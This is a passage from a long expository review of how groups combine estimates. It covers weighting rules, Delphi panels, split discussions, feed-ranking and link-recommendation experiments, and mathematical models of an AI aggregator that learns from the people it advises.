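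None of the four rules can remove a bias that everyone shares, because none can give a result outside the range of the answers. Performance weighting helps in the second row only because one person is less biased than the rest. A better remedy is to learn the size of the bias from earlier questions. For example, people tend to underestimate large quantities. In *Crowd control*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) used the known relationship between the true value and the size of the underestimate to choose which estimates to show people. A collector could also use this relationship to correct the final average.

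In the third row, two people have copied the person who said 130. The median does worst because the copied answer now has a majority. A collector who knew about the copying could count 130 once and take the mean of 130, 90 and 80, which is exactly right. Past accuracy alone would not reveal the copying, since the people who copy may have excellent records.

The best weights therefore depend on how people's errors are related as well as on how large they are. For two unbiased people with error variances v₁ and v₂ and a covariance of c, the weight on the first person that minimises the expected squared error is

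(v₂ − c)/(v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

If v₁ is 1, v₂ is 4 and the correlation is 0.8, then c is 1.6 and the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. The second weight is negative because the second person tends to make the same mistakes as the first, only larger. When the second person's answer is the higher of the two, both are probably too high, so the collector should go below the first person's answer. These weights give an error variance of 0.8, compared with 1 for the first person's answer alone and 2.05 for a simple average.

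Learning such weights takes a lot of data. A group of twelve people has 66 pairwise correlations, and the collector has to estimate each one from questions that both people have answered. Errors in these estimates can easily make the weighted average worse than a plain mean.

Douven's study compared learned weights with simple rules for combining the forecasts of 15 language models. It trained two statistical models on 160 questions and tested them on 94 later ones. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better.

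| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.343 |
| Mean | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) | 0.241 |

The logistic regression gave larger weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors were less correlated with those of the others. The size of a model's weight had almost no relationship with its accuracy, and nine of the 15 weights were negative. Douven concludes that the benefit comes from complementary errors. But a forecaster who said 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25, better than every rule in the table except logistic regression. Some of the gain may therefore have come from making overconfident forecasts more cautious.

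### How many of the best members to include

A simpler use of past performance is to average the best few members and ignore the rest. If errors are independent and unbiased, adding one more person to an equally weighted average of k people helps as long as

new person's error variance < (2 + 1/k) × average error variance of the k people

So it is still worth including someone with twice the error variance of the current members, but not someone with three times as much if the group already has two or more members.

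Almaatouq and colleagues used data from the scatter-plot experiments to rank the 12 members of each group by their performance in earlier rounds, so that a lucky guess in the current round could not get anyone selected. They then averaged the guesses of the top k members for every k from 1 to 12, using the rounds in which networks had had time to adapt.

Dropping the weakest members reduced both the average error and its variability from case to case until about four members were left. With fewer than four, any further fall in average error came with greater variability, and as the group approached one member, both increased. The analysis was exploratory, and four is not a general answer because the best number depends on how much people differ in skill and how well their records reveal it.

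In a group with dynamic ties and full feedback, the members did much of the selection of well-informed people themselves, so a plain average of everyone's revised answers already gives those people extra weight. The average of all 12 members had 16 per cent lower error and 39 per cent less variability than the best person in a group whose members worked alone with feedback.

### The Delphi method

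Instead of correcting for influence afterwards, the collector can control the contact itself. The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, does this with a moderator:

1. Each member of a panel answers privately.
2. The moderator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with the reasons for unusual ones.
3. Members revise their answers privately.
4. The moderator repeats the process for a fixed number of rounds or until answers stop changing, and then combines the final answers.

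Anonymity makes it harder for status to sway people, and the shared summary prevents anyone from gaining influence by talking the most. The moderator also has both the first and revised answers. People can still differ in how much they revise. *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds* (Tian, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern from Delphi experiments in which "swingers" without strong convictions move towards the group, while "holdouts" with strong arguments for an unusual answer keep it. This helps the panel if the holdouts are right.

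The summary people see also affects how they revise their answers. In the model that Madirolas and de Polavieja fitted to the Zurich data, people moved about 53 per cent of the way towards the figure they saw, on a logarithmic scale. With answers as spread out as those in Zurich, showing the arithmetic mean would raise the group's geometric mean by a factor of about 1.7. Showing all the answers would leave the geometric mean unchanged on average. When answers are skewed, a moderator should therefore show the median or the full set.

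### Several separate discussions

A Delphi panel is still one group, so a mistake in the summary or a persuasive bad argument can reach everyone. The collector can limit this by splitting people into small groups that have no contact with the other groups.

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested this on an audience of 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires. Working alone, everyone first answered eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower in metres. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them, after which everyone answered all eight again alone. The main analysis used the 280 groups (1,400 people) with complete data.

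The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49.2 per cent less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. This is possible because the error that remains after averaging so many answers is mainly shared bias, which discussion reduced. But one or two agreed answers were no better than the first answers of the five or ten people who gave them, so the method needs several groups.

Overall, the average of the revised individual answers was even more accurate than the average of the same groups' agreed answers, although this varied by question. Discussion made answers within a group more alike but made the groups' averages differ more from one another. Averaging the revised answers of people who each came from a different group gave 26 per cent less error than averaging those of the same number of people from complete groups. By the formula for effective crowd size, if group members'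 errors have a correlation of 0.5, five members of one group are worth only 1.7 independent people.

The groups seem to have done more than combine numbers. Their agreed answers were more accurate than those produced by applying seven simple rules to the members' first answers, including the mean, the median, the most confident member's answer, and averages weighted by confidence or by resistance to influence. In a laboratory repeat with 100 students, participants gave their highest rating to the explanation that they had shared arguments and reasoned together. The average of four laboratory groups' answers was also more accurate than the average of the audience's 5,180 first answers.

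Answering a second time explains little of the gain, since the average improved by less than 3 per cent on the four questions that nobody discussed. But those were different questions and may have been harder to improve on. The statistical tests also treat 1,000 random samples from the same crowd as independent observations, so the extremely small p-values greatly overstate how certain the result is. With only four discussed questions, it is hard to know how often discussion would reduce a shared bias rather than increase it.

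### Adjusting how open people are to influence

If a group has to keep its existing ties, someone could try to change how strongly its members respond to one another. In recent mathematical work, researchers have studied how strong those responses should ideally be.

Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation*, start from the DeGroot model. In each round, a person moves only part of the way from their current belief to the weighted average they would normally adopt. Call that part their openness. If first answers are unbiased and their errors uncorrelated, the final belief is as accurate as possible when

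openness of person i = α × πᵢ × vᵢ

Here πᵢ is the person's influence weight in the original network, vᵢ is their error variance, and α is any positive constant that keeps everyone's openness at or below 1. People should therefore be less open if they are accurate or have little influence in the original network.

In the example, the manager's influence weight is 5/7 and each assistant's is 1/7. If all three are equally accurate, the manager can keep an openness of 1, but the assistants should have an openness of 0.2, so that each puts a weight of 0.9 on their own belief and 0.1 on the manager's. Everyone then has equal influence, and the group settles at 100 instead of 117. Agreement takes longer, because the gap between the two assistants shrinks by only 10 per cent a round instead of 50 per cent.

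Como and colleagues also prove that a group eventually reaches such an optimum if its members take turns, in random order, setting their own openness to make their own final belief as accurate as possible. This works because everyone ends up with the same belief as long as nobody ignores the others completely, so a change that makes one person's belief more accurate does the same for everyone. But to find their best setting, a person needs totals that depend on everybody else's influence and error variance, which few people could know.

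Tian and colleagues drop the assumption that first answers are unbiased. They use the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which people stay partly attached to their first answers, and choose how open each person is to others' answers so that the biases cancel in the group's average. When the manager and assistants all had an openness of one half, their mean settled at 107. If the manager's openness rises to five-sixths, the three settle at about 112, 97 and 91. Their mean is then exactly 100, because their initial biases of +30, −10 and −20 have equal weight and cancel out.

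If everyone is biased in the same direction, the biases cannot cancel. The group can then minimise its bias by giving all the influence to the least biased person, which means making everyone else fully open to influence. This can be risky because the group no longer averages out random errors. Tian and colleagues put reducing bias first and suggest reducing variance only among solutions that do equally well on bias.

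Their method requires the weights people give one another and some knowledge of their biases. When the biases point in different directions, knowing their relative sizes is enough, and the collector could estimate these from similar questions with known answers. When the biases all point the same way, it is enough to know that direction and who tends to give the lowest or highest answers, but the least biased people must also be able to reach everyone else through the network.

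A collector who knows all this and has the first answers could apply the ideal weights to them directly, without changing anyone's openness. Adjusting openness is more useful when nobody can collect the first answers centrally, as in some networks of sensors or software agents, where openness is a number in a program. Changing it in people is much harder, and neither paper tests its method on them. The same mathematics can also be used to push opinion in a desired direction. *Robust Opinion Maximization* (2026) does this by deriving the levels of stubbornness that produce a chosen distribution of influence.

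Both methods for improving accuracy also assume that people keep the same neighbours. If ties change, the best settings change too, and Tian and colleagues leave that problem for future work.

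## Can an algorithm that decides who hears whom improve beliefs?

People who run online platforms can use algorithms to change who hears whom. An algorithm can suggest new ties, as in "People you may know", or rank posts, which determines how much people hear through the ties they already have. Someone who follows 500 accounts but reads 30 posts a day hears from at most 30 of those accounts that day. In practice the two kinds of algorithm overlap, because many feeds include posts by strangers, and a person who likes such a post may start following its author.

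### Suggesting friends of friends

Platforms commonly mention shared connections and common interests when they publicly explain their suggestions, according to *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026). Counting shared connections can sort people by opinion even though it requires no information about their opinions.

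Suppose a large network has two equal camps, and 80 per cent of each person's ties are to their own camp. If ties are otherwise random, a friend of a friend belongs to a person's own camp 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so suggesting such people at random would make the person's circle slightly more mixed. But someone who shares two friends with that person is in the same camp about 82 per cent of the time, and someone who shares three, about 91 per cent. An algorithm that favours people with many mutual friends will therefore make people's circles less mixed, even if it has no data on who belongs to which camp.

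In *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) found in simulations that the network became prone to polarization when new ties went mainly to people who shared many neighbours, even though nobody was trying to avoid disagreement. Connecting people with few shared neighbours moderated opinions, even in populations where some people moved further from opposing views when they met them.

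*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (Veider, Jäger and Tang, 2026) simulates 100 agents with two equally common opinions, using an adaptive voter model in which agents either copy a neighbour's opinion or replace a tie. An agent replacing a tie can connect to anyone who shares its opinion in one version of the model, but only to a like-minded friend of a friend in the other. With frequent rewiring, the network in the first version usually split into two camps of almost equal size. In the second version, it broke into many small groups and left many agents with no ties. The network fragmented most when it was tightly clustered at the start, and the most common group size was then about eight.

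A likely reason is that an agent limited to friends of friends can never reach anyone outside its own connected group. A small group that loses its last outside tie therefore stays cut off, whereas free choice lets like-minded groups reconnect.

Dantas Franco and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about mutual friends. They simulated suggestions based partly on similar opinions and partly on shared neighbours. Relying heavily on either could polarize and fragment the network. But when similarity of opinion strongly influenced the suggestions, giving shared neighbours a small weight kept the network connected and opinions more moderate. The two models define friend-of-a-friend suggestions differently, which may explain the contrast. Veider and colleagues required the friend of a friend to share the agent's opinion, so their rule could only narrow the choice. In Dantas Franco and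 colleagues' model, suggestions based on shared neighbours did not depend on opinion, so some of them linked people with opposing opinions.

Platforms could also deliberately suggest people with opposing views. Frei, Everall and Ringsmuth (2023), in *Guided rewiring of social networks reduces polarization and accelerates collective action*, found that such ties helped a divided population agree sooner, while ties between similar people slowed agreement down. It made little difference whether the new neighbour came from a nearby or a distant part of the network. However, their model includes a background influence that favours supporters of conservation, so more contact between the camps tends to spread the view the modellers favour. Without that influence, the same ties might spread a mistake just as fast.

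None of these models of tie suggestion includes a correct answer, so they can measure how divided people become but not how accurate their beliefs are. A divided group's mean can still be right, as in the six-person example with two camps.

### Three rewiring algorithms

Burton and colleagues measured accuracy in groups of 16 people estimating the probability of an event. After each round, their three algorithms change who sees whose estimate.

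- The mean-extreme algorithm sends a counterweight to outliers. If the group's mean is below 50 per cent, it shows the lowest estimate to the three people with the highest ones, and if the mean is above 50 per cent, it does the reverse.
- The polarize algorithm protects and amplifies both extremes. The people with the highest and lowest estimates no longer see anyone else's, so they have no reason to change. Two people just below the middle of the ranking see the lowest estimate, and two just above the middle see the highest.
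- The scheduling algorithm ignores the estimates and pairs people so that nobody meets the same partner twice.

With the right pairings, an algorithm can spread all 16 people's information to everyone in four rounds. A person's estimate can reflect two people's information after one round, four people's after two, and all 16 people's after four. If both partners always moved to the midpoint between their estimates, everyone would end at the mean of the 16 first estimates. As in other networks with equal ties, the mean improves only if accurate people revise less than the others.

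The mean-extreme algorithm tends to push the group's mean further from 50 per cent. If the mean is 60 per cent, for example, the three people with the lowest estimates see a high estimate and raise their own, which raises the mean. The new mean is more accurate if the event happens but less accurate if it does not, so the algorithm works best when the group's mean is already on the correct side of 50 per cent.

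In the first simulations, agents received evidence of varying quality, formed an estimate by Bayes's rule, and then revised it over four rounds. The mean-extreme and scheduling algorithms made the group's mean more accurate than fixed ties did, except when the evidence was so good that little could be improved. The polarize algorithm made the mean less accurate. Because the agents interpreted their evidence perfectly, their first estimates leaned towards the truth, and showing extreme estimates to agents in the middle tended to mislead them. When Burton and colleagues gave every agent the same initial bias against the truth, mean-extreme often reduced accuracy and polarize more often helped, though only slightly.

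They then recruited 704 people for an online experiment with 44 groups, 11 for each algorithm and 11 with fixed ties. In January 2021, participants predicted ten events, such as whether Bitcoin would be worth less than $30,000 on 8 February. They gave a probability and a short reason for each prediction, then had four rounds to read their neighbours' answers and revise their own.

The preregistered test found no significant difference in accuracy between the four conditions. With fixed ties, the average squared error of the group's mean was 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50 per cent. Across all conditions, the final mean was on the correct side of 50 per cent in only 228 of 440 cases. Participants seem to have known little about these events, so any arrangement of ties would have had little knowledge to spread.

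In an analysis they had not preregistered, Burton and colleagues also compared each group's error before and after communication. With fixed ties, communication raised the squared error by about 0.02, which was not quite significant. The change was about 0.03 lower with the polarize algorithm than with fixed ties, a difference that was just significant. The overall effect of the algorithms disappeared when the researchers measured plain distance from the truth instead of squared error. Funding limited them to 704 participants instead of the planned 1,280. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the polarize algorithm can stop communication from making groups worse.

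A difference in first answers may explain why polarize did badly in the simulations but not in the experiment. The agents' first estimates were skewed towards the truth, while the participants' had little skew in either direction. To test this, Burton and colleagues ran more simulations, starting from real first answers to the 54 estimation tasks that Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues had reanalysed.

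| Condition | Tasks on which it was the most accurate | Average skewness of first answers on those tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-extreme | 31 | 9.5 |
| Scheduling | 8 | 3.2 |
| Polarize | 15 | 1.6 |
| Fixed ties | 0 | – |

High skewness means a long tail of high guesses. Burton and colleagues rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, so the mean usually lay below the midpoint on highly skewed tasks. In those cases, the mean-extreme algorithm showed the lowest guess to the people with the three highest, which reduced the extreme overestimates. On tasks with little skew, the mean-extreme algorithm made groups less accurate than fixed ties did, while the polarize algorithm reduced accuracy on heavily skewed tasks.

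Averaged over all 54 tasks, the four conditions had almost the same error, so using one algorithm for every question would bring almost no benefit. Any gain depends on matching the algorithm to the skewness of the first answers. An organiser can measure this skewness before anyone communicates and without knowing the correct answer, but Burton and colleagues did not test choosing the algorithm this way on new groups.

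### Ranking posts by votes

Social media feeds mostly contain posts, not numerical estimates. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, tested how the choice of posts changes beliefs. In the first stage, 497 Americans could upvote, downvote or pass on 72 posts arguing for or against claims on six topics. The chance of an upvote was 57 per cent if the post agreed with the person's existing belief and 24 per cent if it did not. More toxic posts attracted more votes in total.

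In the second stage, 995 other people stated their beliefs on the same topics, saw three posts on each, and then stated their beliefs again. The researchers chose the posts in one of five ways.

| Ranking | Posts that people saw |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three |
| Engagement | Those with the most votes, up or down |
| Personalized engagement | Those with the most upvotes from the person's own political side |
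| Bridging | Those with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes |
| Intelligence-based | Those with the most upvotes from the other side and passes from the person's own side |

The intelligence-based ranking is meant to improve accuracy without knowledge of the truth. If a person's own side passes over a post that the other side values, the post may contain what the researchers call "inconvenient facts".

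Three of the topics were predictions. July 2023 turned out to be the hottest July on record, but the S&P 500 share index did not fall between January and July, and President Biden's approval rating was not above 44 per cent at the end of July. The other three were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity.

To compare two rankings, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 from the roughly 200 people in each condition. They calculated how often a group from one condition improved more than a group from the other. A result of 50 per cent means no difference.

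| Intelligence-based ranking compared with | Chance of a better change in the group's mean | Chance of a better change in individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 67% | 80% |
| Personalized engagement | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | 57% | 59% |
| Engagement, not personalized | 17% | 25% |

The ranking designed for accuracy did better than three of the alternatives but clearly worse than showing everyone the posts with the most votes. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes it as more accurate than engagement-based ranking, but in these figures that is true only for personalized engagement-based ranking.

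Bridging is meant to bring people closer together. On the matters of opinion, it had a 65 per cent chance of doing this better than personalized engagement, but only a 35 per cent chance of doing it better than random posts.

The personalized engagement feed, which resembles those on large platforms, had the most consistent results. People who saw it gave the most upvotes and rated its posts the most insightful, but on average they ended up with less accurate beliefs and less consensus than people who saw any other feed.

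The results also varied greatly from topic to topic. An average of 67 per cent over three predictions could mean a modest advantage on all of them, or near-certain wins on two and a near-certain loss on the third. There were also only three predictions, and two of the events did not happen, so a feed that made people doubt every claim would have looked good whatever its posts contained.

Intelligence-based ranking beat random ranking by 1.2 standard deviations in individual accuracy, but that figure compares group averages, which vary much less than individuals do. By a rough calculation, the advantage is less than a tenth of the standard deviation among individuals. The 2026 version of the paper again reports only partial support for bridging and intelligence-based ranking, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* says that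 neither was superior in every situation.

### Experiments on real feeds

On a real platform, people see far more than three posts per topic and can change whom they follow. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced some people's ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones. This considerably changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but the researchers found no effect on political attitudes or polarization. According to *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), researchers in another of the Meta studies showed people less content from like-minded sources and also detected no change in attitudes.

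Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that switching an algorithm off may not undo what it has already done, so finding little change afterward doesn't necessarily mean that feed algorithms have little political effect. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed and the rest had not, so they could measure the effects of switching it off and of switching it on.

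| Effect in standard deviations | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 (not significant) |

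Switching on the ranking algorithm also changed whom people followed, so in effect it suggested ties as well. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who did not switch.

The evidence that this lasts is indirect, because the researchers did not switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. Long-standing users of the algorithmic feed still followed much the same accounts after seven weeks without it. The researchers also compared chronological feeds, which show only posts from followed accounts. In a much smaller sample, people who had newly switched to the algorithm had 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in these feeds than people who had not switched. Someone who then turned the algorithm off would have kept seeing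 posts from those accounts.

This could explain why the Meta experiment found no effect. But people who had chosen the chronological feed on X were older and more educated than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the differences they measured, but acknowledge that unmeasured ones may contribute to the asymmetry.

This experiment measured attitudes, which are not correct or incorrect, so it cannot show whether the algorithm made anyone's beliefs less accurate. The algorithm reduced the share of posts from news outlets from 27 to 11 per cent, which could affect what people know, but the researchers did not test participants' knowledge.

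Another experiment on X changed the ranking instead of switching it off. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a language model to identify posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, a browser extension changed how much of this content 1,256 people saw. Those who saw less felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the shift was about as large as three years of normal change in the United States. However, a change in feelings doesn't show that people's beliefs became more accurate.

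*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), which also measured knowledge, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months, again with a browser extension. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, 9,386 kept it for at least a week. On average, the new rankings reduced hostility towards the other party by only 0.03 standard deviations. The organisers' own account, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, reports no significant change in news knowledge or well-being, a small rise in social trust, and a slightly worse experience for users. The extension worked only on desktop computers, not on phones, and a stronger treatment might have had more effect. Even so, this is the most direct field evidence here on accuracy, and it does not suggest that reranking posts made people better informed.

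*Consensus or conflict*, a review of research on recommender systems, finds the strongest evidence for effects on what people see and weaker evidence for effects on their attitudes. On Bluesky, a smaller social network, chronological feeds and a new ranking called "diversified extremity" showed people less contentious content than engagement-based ranking did, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026).

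Algorithmic ranking does not always narrow what people take in. In the large field experiment reported in *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025), an algorithm showed people less novel content than their peers shared with them. But people engaged so much more with the novel content the algorithm showed them that the content they engaged with was more novel overall.

### Does platform structure matter more than ranking?

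All of these experiments change only the ranking. Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues argue in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality on social media* (2026) that reformers should pay more attention to the platform's structure, meaning who can connect to whom and how. They simulated four structures loosely based on real platforms and ranked posts either newest first or most popular first. Each post had a quality score between −1 and 1 for how informative it was.

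| Average quality of the posts that agents saw | Newest first | Most popular first |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit-like (separate communities) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Facebook-like (friends, groups and pages) | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Twitter-like (a network of followers) | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| TikTok-like (anyone can see anyone's posts) | 0.38 | 0.03 |

In the Reddit-like structure, few posts reached anyone, and those that did typically reached only about two agents, so ranking could change little. In the TikTok-like structure, ranking by popularity gave a few early posts nearly all the attention, and the share of posts that anyone saw fell from 16.9 to 0.2 per cent. The quality of these few posts was close to random, and their average quality ranged from −0.24 to 0.44 across runs.

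The simulation supports the claim that the effect of a ranking depends on the structure, but not the stronger claim that structure matters more than ranking. When posts appeared newest first, the four structures differed in quality by only 0.06, while changing the ranking in the TikTok-like structure made a difference of 0.35. The simulation also used the same popularity ranking for everyone, whereas real platforms personalize their feeds, which might prevent a few posts from taking over completely.

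The result is a reason for caution about field experiments. A ranking that works on X may have no effect on Reddit and do harm on TikTok, so researchers would have to test it on each platform. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* notes that platforms are increasingly restricting researchers' access.

### Who chooses the goal?

Whether an algorithm improves beliefs depends on how improvement is defined, and the definitions conflict. Bridging aims at agreement, but people can agree on a false belief. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen give the example of whether the sea will rise by more than 30 centimetres by 2100.

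The polarize algorithm is designed to make the group mean accurate, partly by sacrificing its members' own accuracy. It keeps two people from hearing anyone and shows extreme estimates to four others. A panel of forecasters might agree to this beforehand because they want a good joint forecast. Social network users mostly have to act on their own beliefs, and they have not agreed to become less accurate to improve an average.

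In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Jason Burton calls the present system "inherently paternalistic", because platform engineers decide what counts as relevant to each user. Giving the engineers a better goal would not remove this problem. When posts appear, nobody knows the truth about most contested questions, and few users have a checkable record of predictions. The designer therefore needs a substitute for accuracy, such as upvotes from the other political side, and whoever picks it influences whose posts spread. Keeping the current ranking also favours some posts. *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center, discusses objections about legitimacy and argues that platforms already reward divisive behaviour with attention.

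Platforms could let users choose their own ranking, as Bluesky is trying. But in the experiment with five rankings, people thought most highly of the feed that left them with the least accurate beliefs, so many might choose that one. Platforms have little commercial reason to offer a feed that people enjoy less, and the University of Copenhagen reports that Burton and his colleagues think regulation may be necessary. A regulator would face the same choice between goals, and users could still leave. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, a co-author of the study, told the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that an algorithm that improves discussion in theory has little value if people abandon the platform.

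The choice is easier to justify on a platform with a stated public purpose. Burton's example is Polis, a web application where people submit short statements about a policy and vote on one another's. Its software groups people by their votes and gives priority to statements that are new, help to distinguish the groups, or may build consensus. Taiwan has used it for public deliberation on how to regulate Uber. The participants did not write the ranking rule, but they joined to deliberate. Polis is also open source, so anyone can inspect how it selects the statements they see.

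## What changes when AI systems become part of the network?

An AI system can answer a million people individually and later learn from what they write, which gives it ties to nearly everyone, in both directions. AI agents also work in groups, exchanging answers before settling on one. Much of the evidence on both arrangements comes from mathematical models and from groups made up entirely of AI agents.

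### An AI that learns from the people it advises

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI aggregator to the DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly average their own and their neighbours' beliefs. Each person starts with one independent, unbiased estimate, while the AI starts with none. The AI takes a weighted average of people's beliefs, people adopt part of its output, and the AI then learns from the beliefs they hold as a result:

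a(t+1) = ρ × a(t) + (1 − ρ) × m(t)

pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ) × (person i's weighted average of current beliefs) + βᵢ × a(t)

Here a(t) is the AI's output, and m(t) is the average of people's current beliefs, weighted by how much each person counts in the training data. The AI's persistence, ρ, is the share of its old output that it keeps at each update, so a low ρ means fast updating. Person i's reliance on the AI is βᵢ.

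Everybody ends up with the same belief. The learning gap is the distance between that belief and the plain average of the first estimates. That average is the best way to combine equally reliable estimates, so the gap measures how badly the group used its information. The average can still miss the truth by chance.

Suppose a majority group is twice the size of a minority group, and a tie within a group is three times as likely as a tie between groups (a homophily of 3 in this model). Members of the majority then give six-sevenths of their attention to their own group, and members of the minority give three-fifths to theirs. Reliance on the AI is 0.3 for everyone and its persistence is 0.5. The majority's first estimates average 120 and the minority's average 60.

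| | Majority's influence weight | Final belief | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of first estimates | 0.667 | 100 | 0 |
| Conversation without AI | 0.737 | 104.2 | 4.2 |
| AI with 90% of training weight on the majority | 0.819 | 109.1 | 9.1 |
| AI with 50% of training weight on the majority | 0.618 | 97.1 | 2.9 |

When people only talk to each other, the majority has too much influence, which pulls people's views away from the plain average. Adding an AI that learns mostly from the majority more than doubles that gap. An AI that weights the majority and minority equally overcorrects toward the minority, but people's views still end up closer to the plain average than they would without the AI.

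Within a few rounds, the AI's output begins to feed back into its own training. With 90 per cent of the training weight on the majority, the AI's first output is 114. After one round of conversation, the majority's average is 111 and the minority's is 84. In the next round, members of the minority hear an average of 95 from people and 114 from the AI, so they move to 101. When the AI is next trained on these beliefs, 30 per cent of its input is its own earlier output. That output is counted more than once, as repeated sources are in ordinary DeGroot averaging.

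In this example, any training weight on the majority between about 46 and 74 per cent would reduce the gap, and about 60 per cent would remove it. Weighting the groups by size, which puts 67 per cent on the majority, still gives the majority slightly too much influence (0.702) because the AI keeps learning from beliefs that conversation has already shifted towards the majority's. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if π is the ratio of the majority's size to the minority's, and everyone relies on the AI equally, a training weight above π²/(π² + 1) always makes learning worse. For a ratio of 2, that limit is 80 per cent, which is also the most influence the majority could get from conversation alone at any level of homophily.

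### How fast should the AI update?

An AI company will not know exactly how segregated people's ties are, or how much each of the two groups relies on its product. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore call an improvement robust only if the same training weights reduce the learning gap at every level of homophily within a given range, however much each group relies on the product.

Equal training weights fail this test. They reduced the gap when homophily was 3. When homophily is 1.5, however, conversation alone gives the majority an influence weight of 0.696, close to the fair value of 0.667, and the AI lowers it to 0.615, which is further from the fair value.

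The main theorem establishes a threshold for persistence, or how slowly the AI updates. Some range of training weights robustly improves learning if the AI updates more slowly than the threshold requires, but no range does if it updates faster. The threshold depends on group sizes and the range of homophily, and the theorem gives no general figure for it.

The formula for the final belief suggests why slow updating helps. When the persistence ρ is close to 1, the AI's output stays near its first value, which it calculated from people's estimates before they had talked, and people's beliefs gradually move toward that value. In the example, with training weights that match the groups' sizes, the majority's final influence is 0.702 at a persistence of 0.5, 0.681 at 0.9 and 0.668 at 0.99. But the benefit depends on when the AI starts learning. If it arrived after years of conversation, it would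 preserve beliefs that conversation had already distorted.

Failing the robustness test means that no range of training weights is safe in every case, including cases where one group relies on the AI almost completely and the other hardly at all. It does not mean that the AI does harm. The theorem's proof covers only ranges of homophily that start above twice the size ratio and extend beyond 20 times that ratio. For a majority twice the minority's size, the range must start above 4 and reach beyond 40, so the proof does not cover the example with a homophily of 3. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the result may hold more widely.

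### One AI for every topic, or several?

So far everyone has had evidence about the same question. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider two topics, each known to only one group. Suppose the majority knows about farming and the minority about fishing. The true value is 1 for both topics, and people without evidence start at 0. Each topic has a local aggregator that learns only from the group that knows about it. In the table, people's reliance is 0.3 on a global AI, 0.3 on their own group's local aggregator and 0.2 on the other group's, and persistence is again 0.5.

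| Final belief (the truth is 1) | Farming | Fishing |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation without AI | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| One global AI, 90% of training weight on farmers | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| One global AI, 50% of training weight on farmers | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Two local aggregators | 0.86 | 0.59 |

With one global AI, the two beliefs always add up to 1, so any training weights that improve learning on one topic make it worse on the other. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local aggregators always do better than conversation alone on both topics, and that replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one.

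The global AI does badly here because it must use the same training weights for every topic. A large AI system that gave more weight to fishers on fishing and to farmers on farming would avoid the problem. The proof therefore supports matching sources to topics more than it supports keeping AI systems small. Uninformed people also do a lot of damage in this model because they state a belief of 0 instead of admitting they don't know.

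### What the aggregator model leaves out

The AI in this model has no knowledge of its own. Real AI systems also learn from textbooks, measurements and databases, which could completely change the result. In a DeGroot network, if a source never changes its answer, everyone who keeps giving it some weight, directly or through others, eventually adopts that answer. So if the AI's output always included a small fixed share of an outside source, the whole population would end up believing that source. This would remove the population's error if the source were right, but would give everyone the source's error if it were wrong.

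Each person in the model receives one private estimate and no later evidence. That assumption may suit a question about the distant future, but someone who asks an AI how to repair a pump soon finds out whether the advice worked. Later evidence can correct a distorted consensus as long as people keep collecting it. The researchers in Zollman's model stopped testing a treatment once they believed it was inferior, and an AI that convinced everyone a treatment was inferior could also end the testing.

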